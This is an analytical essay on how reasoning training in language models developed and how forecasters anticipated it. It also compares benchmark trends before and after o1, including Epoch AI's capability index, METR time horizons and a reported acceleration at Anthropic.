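Researchers found most of the ingredients of reasoning training separately. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained one model, the verifier, to judge another model's solutions to school mathematics problems. They sampled 100 solutions to each problem and kept the one the verifier rated highest, which selected better answers without teaching the model that wrote them to reason better. With this method, a model with 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed one with 175 billion that answered once, a gain equal to a roughly 30-fold increase in size. Beyond about 400 samples, accuracy began to fall because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rated highly.

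A month later, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) published *Show Your Work*, in which they trained models to write the steps of a calculation on a "scratchpad" before answering. Accuracy in evaluating polynomials rose from 31.8 to 50.7 per cent. The models learned from correct steps that the researchers supplied, so the method worked only where someone already knew the procedure.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) removed the need for that training in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put eight worked examples in the prompt, which raised the score of PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time, from 17.9 to 56.9 per cent on the school problems that Cobbe's team had used. The technique helped little in models below about 100 billion parameters. Users also couldn't improve the results further by running the model for longer, because PaLM wrote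 a few lines and stopped, and nothing in the process taught it to notice errors.

The closest precedent for reasoning training is *STaR*, by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022). They had a model write out its reasoning, trained it on the chains that ended in the right answer, and repeated the process. This is close to the loop that produced R1-Zero, and it appeared two and a half years before o1-preview. But a model with 6 billion parameters reached only 10.7 per cent accuracy on school maths problems, compared with 5.8 per cent for the same model trained to answer directly. The base model was weak and its chains were short. The method also discarded failed attempts, whereas GRPO makes them less likely.

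Voting, which means taking the most common of many answers, also improved scores, but adding more answers soon stopped helping. Brown's slides give the example of Minerva, a Google model trained for mathematics. Voting raised its score on the MATH benchmark from 33.6 to 50.3 per cent, with the gains levelling off before 100 samples.

OpenAI then tried checking every step of a solution. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions as right or wrong. A checker trained on these labels chose one of 1,860 solutions to each problem, and its choice was correct for 78.2 per cent of a sample from MATH. The figure was 72.4 per cent for a checker trained only on final answers and 69.6 per cent for voting. The labels were expensive, and generating 1,860 solutions per problem took a lot of computation. The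 checker also did not improve the model that wrote the solutions.

In August 2024, a month before o1-preview was released, Snell, Lee and colleagues studied how best to use a fixed amount of inference computing in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. By choosing the method according to each question's difficulty, they got similar results to picking the best of many samples with about a quarter of the computing. On questions that a small model could sometimes solve, extra inference could help it outperform a model 14 times larger. On the hardest questions, extra inference helped very little, and more pretraining was more effective.

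Before o1's release, published work had shown that language models could reason in writing, learn from their own successes, and give better answers with more computation at inference. But no one had published a large model trained by reinforcement learning to write very long chains of reasoning. The nearest attempt used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek introduced in February 2024, and produced a modest gain, raising a 7-billion-parameter model's MATH score from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent. Anyone extrapolating from that result would have expected much smaller gains than o1 achieved.

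### Forecasts that gave a date or a size

Brown had publicly predicted the direction of the shift by February 2023, before he joined OpenAI. In Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), he noted that language models were scaling up in training while the compute used for each answer stayed fixed, and said that using more compute at inference could bring "huge, huge gains". But he called how to do this a big open question and gave no date.

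Five months later, Epoch AI published estimates of size. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, examined five techniques and estimated how much training compute a developer could save by spending more on each answer. They expected the trade to depend on the task:

| Kind of task | Extra inference compute | Training compute it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't depend on specific facts | 10–100x | about 10x |
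| Tasks that involve sequential reasoning or split into easier parts | 100–1,000x | about 100x |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 100,000–1,000,000x | 1,000–10,000x |

They pointed out that the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was roughly a hundredfold increase in training compute, leaving aside better algorithms. On their figures, someone in 2023 could have expected extra inference to improve a model's reasoning by about one GPT generation. Epoch AI later estimated the gain from reasoning training at about 10x, with a range of 1x to 100x, which suggests that this expectation was roughly right, though perhaps a little high.

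Some of the agreement may be luck. Villalobos and Atkinson based their estimates on techniques such as tree search and repeated sampling, and gave none for chain of thought. They explained that a model either used chain of thought or did not, so they could not plot performance against effort. Reasoning training removed that obstacle by producing models that keep improving as their chains get longer. The forecasters estimated the size of the gain reasonably well but did not know that it would come from chain of thought.

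They also repeated the Hex experiment and found that the rate at which search could replace training, which Jones had estimated, was not constant. For weak players, replacing a tenfold increase in training took about 40 times as much search. For players close to perfect, it took much less, and at perfect play the trade-off disappeared. This was a reason not to apply a single rate to language models.

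Their commercial forecast was less accurate. They expected companies to keep inference cheap, because a popular model answers so many questions that inference costs far more than training. In their example, 300 million people each asking one question a day would generate about 110 trillion tokens in a year, and serving them would cost about ten times as much as training a model the size of GPT-3. They concluded that much more capable versions, using more inference, would exist but not be available at scale. OpenAI instead offered o1-preview to paying ChatGPT users immediately, though with a low weekly limit on messages.

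MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* later checked the technical estimate against reasoning models' scores on GPQA Diamond. To reach 70 per cent, a model with a tenth of the training compute needed about 14 times as many tokens (1.6 million instead of 111,300). That fits the forecast of 10 to 100 times, but the forecast was for compute, not tokens. A smaller model uses less compute per token, so the actual increase in compute may have been somewhat smaller than predicted.

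In December 2023, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* found that some improvements made after pretraining raised performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have, at less than 1 per cent of the cost. A forecaster who used this as a base rate would not have been surprised by another gain of about 10x, but could not have predicted which idea would produce it or in which year.

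Aschenbrenner (2024) made the forecast that came closest to describing o1. In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, he expected large gains from "unhobbling", his term for removing obstacles that stop a model from using abilities it already has. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 review of his predictions, he counted these gains on top of growth in training compute and algorithmic efficiency. He put each of those at about half an order of magnitude a year, which together would multiply effective compute about tenfold every year.

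One obstacle was that chatbots answered after the equivalent of a few minutes' thought. Aschenbrenner suggested that a little reinforcement learning might teach a model to correct its errors, plan and search, so that it could usefully spend millions of tokens on a problem. Based on how training and inference trade off in board games, he estimated that 10,000 times more inference might be worth about 1,000 times more pretraining. Jones's formula for that trade-off gives about 2,500, so Aschenbrenner rounded down.

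He was right about the direction and close on the mechanism. His figure for size is harder to judge, because he had in mind a model that works for the equivalent of months, and o1 thought for seconds or minutes. He gave no separate date for this step, which was one of several he expected by about 2027. *Situational Awareness Summarized* lists it alongside giving models background documents, as one would give a new employee, and teaching them to use computers as people do.

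Aschenbrenner's forecast is also weaker evidence of what outsiders could have known than its date suggests. He had worked at OpenAI, which by then had been developing its reasoning models for months. He wrote that the essay relied on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip". Reuters had reported on OpenAI's Q* project in November 2023, so the gossip may have included a good deal about reasoning. Villalobos and Atkinson published before that report, so their forecast, though less specific, is a better test of whether outsiders could have foreseen the shift.

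### Why the timing was hard to predict

Even the people closest to the work disagreed about when it would succeed. Brown told Latent Space that when he and Ilya Sutskever had a meal together in late 2021, both thought language models needed a general way to reason. Brown expected this to take a long time, which was one reason he thought human-level AI was far off. Sutskever thought it might not be that hard, and Brown later concluded that Sutskever had been right.

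According to Brown, OpenAI had conclusive early results by October or November 2023, after a gradual series of weaker ones. Colleagues still argued about whether the method would generalise and how much computing power to divert to it from other projects. One researcher who had seen the results thought OpenAI was overrating them and left for a competitor before o1 came out. The researcher changed their mind only when colleagues at the new company reacted to o1 with alarm and reorganised their research around it.

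These are one participant's recollections of a success, and they may make the events seem tidier than they were. But the story of the departing researcher suggests that the size of the advance was not obvious. If someone with access to OpenAI's internal results underestimated it, forecasters who could see only published papers had little basis for confidence.

The timing also depended on how good base models had become. Brown thinks reasoning training could have come somewhat earlier but would have achieved almost nothing with GPT-2. He compares this to asking a pigeon to think hard about chess. The weak result from *STaR* is consistent with his view. Predicting the date would have required knowing how capable a base model had to be for reasoning training to work, and nobody had published a way to estimate that.

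### The ideas that did not lead to o1

A history that runs from AlphaGo through *STaR* to o1 makes the outcome look inevitable because it leaves out the alternatives, many of which seemed at least as promising at the time. Brown told Sequoia Capital that after GPT-3 succeeded without deep reinforcement learning, many researchers lost faith in that field. His colleague Ilge Akkaya had joined OpenAI believing that robotics was the way forward. Other developers built elaborate systems that called an ordinary language model many times to imitate reasoning. According to Brown, reasoning models later did better without most of that machinery.

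Explicit tree search was probably the most popular candidate, since it had worked well in games. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gave it strong support by showing that GPT-4 solved 4 per cent of a set of arithmetic puzzles with an ordinary chain of thought, but 74 per cent when a program had it propose, judge and explore several partial solutions. The name Q* encouraged the same expectation, because it resembles A*, a classic search algorithm.

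The belief persisted after o1's release. In late 2024, outside experts trying to work out its method still considered tree search a serious possibility, and the computer scientist Alexander Rush thought rewards for individual steps were the most likely explanation. DeepSeek tried both approaches without success. Tree search was difficult because text offers far more possible continuations than a board game offers moves, and because it was hard to train a model to judge unfinished reasoning. Plain reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning was enough for DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

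R1-Zero is not proof of how o1 worked, but members of the o1 team describe something similar. They first tried longer thinking only as a baseline, a simple method to compare cleverer ideas against. Hunter Lightman recalled that Brown kept asking why they didn't let the model think for longer, and that the model improved whenever they let it.

Christiano's argument that a weaker version usually comes first can hold even if nobody can pick the winning version in advance. The large number of competing ideas supports his argument, since it raised the chance that at least one would work. But anyone who had to prepare for a particular advance, such as a rival company or a regulator, would have gained little from knowing only that some idea would probably work.

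### What forecasters expected of the test scores

Forecasts made before o1 are the best protection against hindsight bias. In August 2021, professional forecasters in a project run by the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt predicted that the best score on MATH would be 12.7 per cent in June 2022 and 52 per cent in June 2025. Minerva reached 50.3 per cent in June 2022, almost four times the forecast for that date and close to the forecast for 2025.

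o1's 94.8 per cent came nine months before the date for which the forecasters had predicted 52 per cent. This looks like evidence for a jump, but the forecast had failed long before reasoning models arrived. Lightman's team had reached 78.2 per cent in May 2023, though only by choosing among 1,860 attempts. The 2021 forecasters underestimated ordinary progress in language models so badly that their error cannot tell us how much reasoning training added.

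Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In February 2022, Christiano put the chance at less than 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 16 per cent. Reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky, although he too had thought it unlikely.

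However, DeepMind had come within one point of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, two months before o1-preview. Its system used reinforcement learning and search to write formal proofs, which a program can check. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the system took up to three days on some of them, far longer than contestants get. Even so, much of the surprise in olympiad mathematics came from a different method, before any reasoning model was public.

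GPQA is even less useful here, because it came out only in November 2023, ten months before o1-preview. No well-known set of forecasts about it seems to exist from that period.

The surviving forecasts expected models to reach the new scores much later than they did, which is consistent with a jump. But the forecasts were also too late for scores that models reached without reasoning training, so their error is only weak evidence for a jump. A better test would need forecasts made in the first half of 2024, by people who had already adjusted their expectations after Minerva and GPT-4, for benchmarks on which models still scored far below the maximum.

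## How large the gains were against earlier trends

Researchers can estimate the size of the advance by comparing test scores with earlier trends. Too few people forecast those scores just before o1 for their errors to provide an estimate. On the broadest measure, o1 was roughly a year to a year and a half ahead of trend, and progress since then has been about twice as fast as before. Both figures depend heavily on the baseline, and part of the acceleration may have begun before any reasoning model was public.

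### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

The most thorough public test is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from April of that year. The researchers fitted several kinds of curve to past scores and checked which kind best predicted later ones. They used four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), extended back to March 2022
- METR's time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate, on a logarithmic scale
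- an index of mathematical ability that they built from several benchmarks
- an index that they built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models must submit working machine-learning code

They fitted eight curves to each measure, with t standing for time:

| Curve | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | The rate of progress never changes |
| Separate lines | a + bt for each group | Reasoning models can start higher and improve faster |
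| Line with a possible break | Up to two straight segments | The rate can change once, at any date |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | The rate rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | The rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | The rate rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | The rate rises by the same percentage each year |
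| Hyperbolic | a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | The score goes to infinity at a fixed date |

A flexible curve can fit almost any past data, so the researchers judged the curves by how well they predicted later scores. For the ECI, they fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions were from the scores of the next six months. They then added one more release, refitted the curves and repeated the test, a method called expanding-window validation. They chose six months as the main test period before comparing results, and also tried shorter and longer periods.

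For the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best.

The study's evidence that progress accelerated is stronger than its evidence for the shape of the acceleration. When the researchers removed single observations, or a tenth of the data at a time, other accelerating curves also did well on each of the three measures. Most of the accelerating curves considered bend gradually, without a jump, so a smooth speed-up remains possible. The researchers also had the benefit of hindsight when fitting the separate lines, because they chose where to divide the models after scores had risen.

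Epoch AI points out that developers began using written reasoning, more reinforcement learning and more inference compute within the same few months, so it is impossible to tell from the trend which of these mattered most.

WeirdML V2 may differ because it gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers had not focused on in reinforcement learning. It also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a real break could be hard to detect. But the three measures that accelerated come mostly from mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

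### How far o1 was ahead of the trend

The ECI allows a direct calculation of the jump. For each model, Epoch AI estimates a capability C, which becomes the ECI score. For each benchmark it estimates a difficulty D and a slope α, by fitting

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Each extra point of C therefore multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A gap of about 13 points separates Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 7 per cent of a practice version of the AIME, from o1, which solved 73 per cent at its medium effort setting.

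Epoch AI finds, in data from 1 September 2026, that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. The best models without reasoning training gained 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Each figure is the slope of a straight line fitted to the models that set a record in their group, 13 reasoning models and 10 others.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 20 June 2024, was the best model before reasoning training. The full version of o1 scored 142.7 on 17 December, about half a year later. AI Impacts' formula gives

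(142.7 − 130.0) ÷ 6 − 0.5 = 1.6 years

At 6 points a year, the best model would have stood at about 133.0 by then, so o1 was 9.7 points above the line. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which went back to December 2021, found a rate of about 8 points a year before the acceleration. The same calculation at that rate gives 1.1 years. Later models can be compared with the old line in the same way:

| Model | Release | ECI | Years ahead at 6 points a year | Years ahead at 8 points a year |
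|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 3.4 | 2.1 |

The lead is smaller if one compares o1 with the best ordinary model of the same month, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 135.2 six days before o1 came out. The 7.5-point gap equals 1.2 years of progress at the lower rate and 0.9 years at the higher one.

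AI Impacts compares each record with the one before it, which divides the jump into two steps of less than a year each. The smaller model o1-mini, released alongside o1-preview in September 2024, scored 136.6 and was 0.9 years ahead of the line from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. o1 added another 0.7 years in December.

The choice of company matters more. OpenAI's models had barely improved on the index since GPT-4, going from 126.2 in March 2023 to 129.1 with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. At that rate, about 2 points a year, o1 was 6.3 years ahead of the company's trend. Anthropic's ordinary models had gained about 12 points a year between February and October 2024, so its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was only about three months ahead of trend. The frontier of the whole industry is a better baseline for judging AI progress, because rivals could overtake OpenAI while its models were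 improving slowly.

Uncertainty in o1's score matters less than uncertainty about the earlier rate. Epoch AI gives the score a 90 per cent interval of 140.9 to 143.7. With the earlier rate held fixed, the lead of 1.6 years could be anything from 1.3 to 1.8.

None of these results comes near AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. At a trend of 6 points a year, o1 would have needed a score of about 193 to reach it, far above the 166 that GPT-6 Astra reached almost two years later. The industry-wide figures for o1 also fall short of Greenblatt's two-year threshold for a huge jump. GPT-5 was 2.2 years ahead of the old trend, but developers built up that lead over more than a year.

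### How much of the lead came from a steeper slope

Epoch AI's two fitted lines separate the level jump from the change in slope. On 12 September 2024, when o1-preview came out, the line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the line for other models at 132.6. The level jump was therefore 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. After that, the gap between the lines widened by 8 points a year:

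| Date | Points from the level jump | Points from the steeper slope | Total | Share from the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 6.8 | 31% |
| August 2025 | 4.7 | 7.2 | 11.9 | 61% |
| June 2026 | 4.7 | 13.9 | 18.6 | 75% |

By June 2026, three-quarters of the lead came from the slope. The totals are somewhat smaller than the leads in the previous table because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about one point below its group's line, which makes later gains measured from it look larger. o1 was also almost two points above the line for reasoning models.

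Under AI Impacts' rule, a run of surprising results eventually becomes the new trend. Measured against a trend of 14 points a year, GPT-5 was only about a week ahead of the pace set by the previous record holder, o3-pro, and Claude Fable 5 was slightly behind the pace set by GPT-5.5 Pro. On this index, reasoning training brought one modest jump, followed by steady progress at a faster rate than before.

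Forecasts from the new line have also been accurate so far. Epoch AI fitted it to models released up to June 2026 and projected a score of 165.3 for early September. GPT-6 Astra came out that week and scored about 166. Extending the old line from 2024 would have given about 145.

### What METR's time horizons add

METR first estimated, in March 2025, that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. It gave a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series and 89 days for models released since 2024. At those rates, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.6 or 17 in a year, respectively. The 196-day figure includes the faster recent growth, so growth before 2024 was probably slower than that figure suggests.

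These rates imply a large change in slope, but the early reasoning models show little sign of a jump in level. The next table compares METR's original measurements, as reproduced by Epoch AI, with a time horizon that starts at GPT-4's 5.4 minutes in March 2023 and doubles every seven months.

| Model | Release | Measured horizon (minutes) | Seven-month trend (minutes) | Position relative to the trend |
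|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 | 32 | 4 months behind |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 | 44 | 1 month behind |
| o3 | April 2025 | 91 | 64 | 4 months ahead |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 | 93 | 4 months ahead |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 133 | 8 months ahead |

The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no reasoning training, but it had a time horizon of 30 minutes on METR's tasks, which are mostly in software. That was longer than the time horizon of o1-preview, the first public reasoning model.

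This comparison makes progress look more continuous in two ways. METR made its seven-month estimate after o1 came out, so o1's result helped to set the trend. The trend line also smooths over a slow period. Claude 3 Opus reached only 6.4 minutes in February 2024, and the best model before it reached 8.6, so horizons had grown by less than a factor of two in the year after GPT-4. Against that year's growth, o1's 39 minutes would look like a large jump. This may be why Epoch AI, which fitted separate lines, found a level jump on time horizons too.

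METR's later corrections changed individual values more than the trend. The January update raised the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 to 320 minutes. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical modelling, which lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent cut equals only about a month of progress at a doubling time of 89 days.

The test also has too few long tasks. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current set, and could only say that Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. If the curve flattens, the cause could be the limits of the test, and a further acceleration might not show up in the results.

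Results also depend on how reliable the model has to be. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, that model's time horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, about the same as older models. METR attributed the upper limit of its estimate, more than 20 hours, to a shortage of test data. For work that requires high reliability, the gain by late 2025 was much smaller than the gain measured at 50 per cent.

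### Whether the acceleration began before o1

Before the April 2026 study, Epoch AI had looked for a single break in the ECI using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The researchers fitted two connected straight lines, tried 5,000 dates for the break and kept the one with the smallest error. That date was 8 April 2024, five months before the release of o1-preview. Progress was 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 after it.

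Two lines fitted the data better than one, even after a penalty for their extra parameters. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the data, two lines scored better 80 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the penalty. The date of the break is less certain, with a 90 per cent interval from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, which ends more than three weeks before o1-preview's release. The same method gives a smaller break of 40 per cent in METR's time horizons, in October 2024, a month after the release.

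If the ECI did accelerate in April 2024, public reasoning models cannot have started it. One explanation is that the method gave the wrong date. It fits lines that have to meet, so it cannot represent a sudden jump in scores and instead places the change in slope too early. The later study's figures show how large this error could be. Reasoning models started 4.7 points above the other line, and their line was steeper by 8 points a year. Extended backwards, the two lines meet 4.7 ÷ 8 = 0.6 years earlier, in February 2024. The method could therefore show a jump in September as an acceleration that began in the spring.

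The other explanation is that progress had already sped up among models without reasoning training. Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 in February 2024, only 0.3 points more than GPT-4 almost a year before. Over the next four months, Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the record to 130.0, a pace of about 11 points a year. Models without reasoning training kept up roughly that pace through February 2025, when GPT-4.5 reached 137.6.

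A straight line at 6 points a year averages a year of near standstill with a year of fast progress, so it fits neither year well. GPT-4 is about 3 points above the line, Claude 3 Opus is almost 3 points below it, and GPT-4.5 is about 2 points above it.

If 11 points a year is the right baseline, o1 was only about eight months ahead of trend, and the slope for reasoning models was about 1.3 times the earlier one instead of more than twice. But that baseline is shaky because it starts at the end of a standstill, which makes the pace look fast, and depends on a few models with uncertain scores. The 90 per cent interval for Claude 3 Opus, for example, runs from 122.1 to 128.9.

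Both explanations probably contain some truth. Forcing the lines to meet can explain the April date even if progress did not speed up earlier, but ordinary models' scores do rise faster from early 2024. Developers may also have used more reinforcement learning in ordinary models before releasing reasoning models, in which case the same change would have shown up in two stages.

### Whether both measures exaggerate the change

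The breaks in the ECI and in METR's time horizons may share a measurement artefact, so they may not be independent signs of acceleration. Both measures rely on tasks with easily checked answers, and such tasks suit reinforcement learning. If developers became much better at training models for these tasks in particular, both measures would accelerate even if AI as a whole did not.

Suppose a new method raises ability in mathematics and coding by 10 points and ability in everything else by 2. An index that gives mathematics and coding four-fifths of its weight rises by 8.4 points, while one that gives them a fifth rises by 3.6. The acceleration would be real for mathematics and coding, but the first index would exaggerate it for AI in general. Epoch AI says it would like to add benchmarks from other fields, but few of them cover a wide enough range of models.

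More frequent releases can also make progress look faster. Epoch AI checked for this by drawing straight lines between record-setting models, and the main conclusions of its April study held.

The data from before 2023 are another weakness, and Epoch AI warns against relying on them. The interval for GPT-3.5, for example, runs from 104 to 122 points. Excluding the early scores did not substantially change the result of the break analysis, but it shortens the baseline and gives more weight to the slow year after GPT-4.

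The objection that the acceleration is an artefact is therefore stronger against the general claim that AI progress doubled than against the narrower claim about mathematics and coding. WeirdML V2 shows that even a coding test can lack the acceleration, though the series is too short to be strong evidence on its own.

### Anthropic's later acceleration

In November 2026 METR reported a second doubling in the pace of progress, this time at one company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the increase since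 October 2025 on Anthropic's own version of the ECI was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR also found that Anthropic's benchmark progress over the past year matched its progress over the two years from October 2023. Chan and Huamani quote this finding in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

Few outsiders can check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's caveats resemble the problems with the 2024 break. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also thought the figure could be too low if AI automated more research tasks.

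Public scores suggest that progress accelerated, but they are not enough to establish a precise rate. On Epoch AI's index, the score of Anthropic's best model rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025. From then until the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by about 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast. Claude Opus 5, released in July, did not beat Fable 5, so extending the period to that release lowers the ratio to 1.5.

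METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration, though it was very uncertain about this figure. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The speed-up was larger than some specialists had expected. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

AI assistance is a poor explanation for the 2024 break, because coding agents were not yet good enough to speed up research much. A commenter, popst, makes this point about the ECI and argues that the acceleration may be temporary, because companies are scaling up expensive new methods from a very low starting point. The ECI trend held steady up to September 2026, which is evidence against an early slowdown at the industry's frontier but does not rule out a later one.

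nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running series of short posts, proposed a different link in November 2026. The 2024 break in the industry's frontier was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI, which then overtook its rivals. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Each company would then have sped up once, so the frontier's rate would not have doubled twice. nostalgebraist suggests that the METR report may have recorded the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later at Anthropic.

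The timing is a problem for this idea because Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before its trend changed. nostalgebraist's argument works only if the change came from scaling up reinforcement learning and the first use of the method had a smaller effect. That is possible, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet was only slightly ahead of Anthropic's trend. But METR, which saw internal data that nostalgebraist did not, attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance.

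Anthropic's recent gains may also include another level jump. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Claude Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data quite well. Todd had warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain.

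If nostalgebraist is right, other companies' trends should also have steepened when those companies first spent heavily on reinforcement learning. If AI assistance is the main cause, each company's trend should steepen when its researchers gain access to capable agents. Companies rarely publish either date, and the two dates may now be close together at the largest companies.

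## Where the gains were large and where they were small

Combined measures show how fast AI improved overall, but not which kinds of task improved. Reasoning training brought very large gains in competition mathematics and programming, and almost none in creative writing. Its effect varied even within a single benchmark. OpenAI published scores by subject for GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions, with one attempt per question:

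| Subject | GPT-4o | o1 | Growth in the ratio of right to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 8.8x |
| Chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 2.7x |
| Biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 1.4x |

GPT-4o was slightly better at biology than at physics, but o1 improved on it far more in physics, probably because physics questions more often need a long calculation, while biology questions depend more on knowing the facts. There are few biology questions, so the exact figure for biology is uncertain.

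### How a percentage can make steady progress look abrupt

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that a test can compare models only in the middle of its range, and that models improve so quickly that they spend little time there. A bad model and a terrible one both score 0 per cent, and a good model and an excellent one may both score 100. This bunching of scores follows from the logistic curve that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses to turn a model's ability and a test's difficulty into an expected score.

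Suppose the curve's slope is 1, ability starts at 0 and rises by 2 every year, and two tests have difficulties of 3 and 7.

| Year | Ability | Score on the easier test | Score on the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2 | 27% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 4 | 73% | 5% |
| 3 | 6 | 95% | 27% |
| 4 | 8 | 99% | 73% |
| 5 | 10 | 99.9% | 95% |

The harder test alone would show two years of near failure and then a leap from 5 to 73 per cent in the next two, while the easier test alone would suggest that progress had almost stopped by year 4. New benchmarks tend to resemble the harder test because their designers choose questions that current models fail.

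The ratio of right to wrong answers removes this distortion. In the example, it grows by a factor of about 7.4 every year on both tests. A sudden gain in ability still causes a sudden rise in the ratio, so the logistic curve cannot explain every jump. On the AIME, o1's ratio was 28 times GPT-4o's.

### Competition mathematics and the Olympiad bet

Within a year of o1's announcement, reasoning models could solve almost all AIME problems. Epoch AI put the problems from three 2025 contests on a ten-point difficulty scale and found that several models scored above 95 per cent on those rated 2 to 5, a range that covers the first 13 of the AIME's 15 problems. GPT-5 solved the last two types of problem 69 per cent of the time, but it solved each one at least once in four attempts, so its remaining weakness there was reliability.

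The International Mathematical Olympiad is harder and requires written proofs. Its six problems in 2025 were rated 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9 for difficulty. The experimental models that reached the gold-medal score solved all but the one rated 9. Epoch AI gave the public version of Google's Deep Think two problems from the 2024 Olympiad, rated 8 and 9, and it failed all ten attempts at each. In 2025 there was clearly a limit to how hard a problem these models could solve, but its position is uncertain because so few problems were at the top of the scale.

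Christiano and Yudkowsky had bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at 16 per cent. In their exchange of November 2021, Christiano started at about 1 per cent for a gold medal by 2024 and under 4 per cent by the end of 2025. He raised his figure after looking through ten years of past problems and noticing that four solutions out of six had sometimes been enough for gold.

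*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) set the terms of a bet with Yudkowsky on whether an AI built before the International Math Olympiad could win gold under the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had spoken more loosely of the capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano argued for the stricter wording on the page of a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. According to a comment under his original post, he later confirmed that the market should resolve to yes. He had also given a probability of less than 4 per cent that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and the gold-medal models of 2025 did not solve it.

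Yudkowsky thought the result was twice as likely as Christiano did, so it shifts the odds between them by a factor of two in Yudkowsky's favor. Christiano expressed this as one bit of credit for Yudkowsky, because log₂(16 ÷ 8) = 1. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned only log₂(92 ÷ 84), or about an eighth of a bit.

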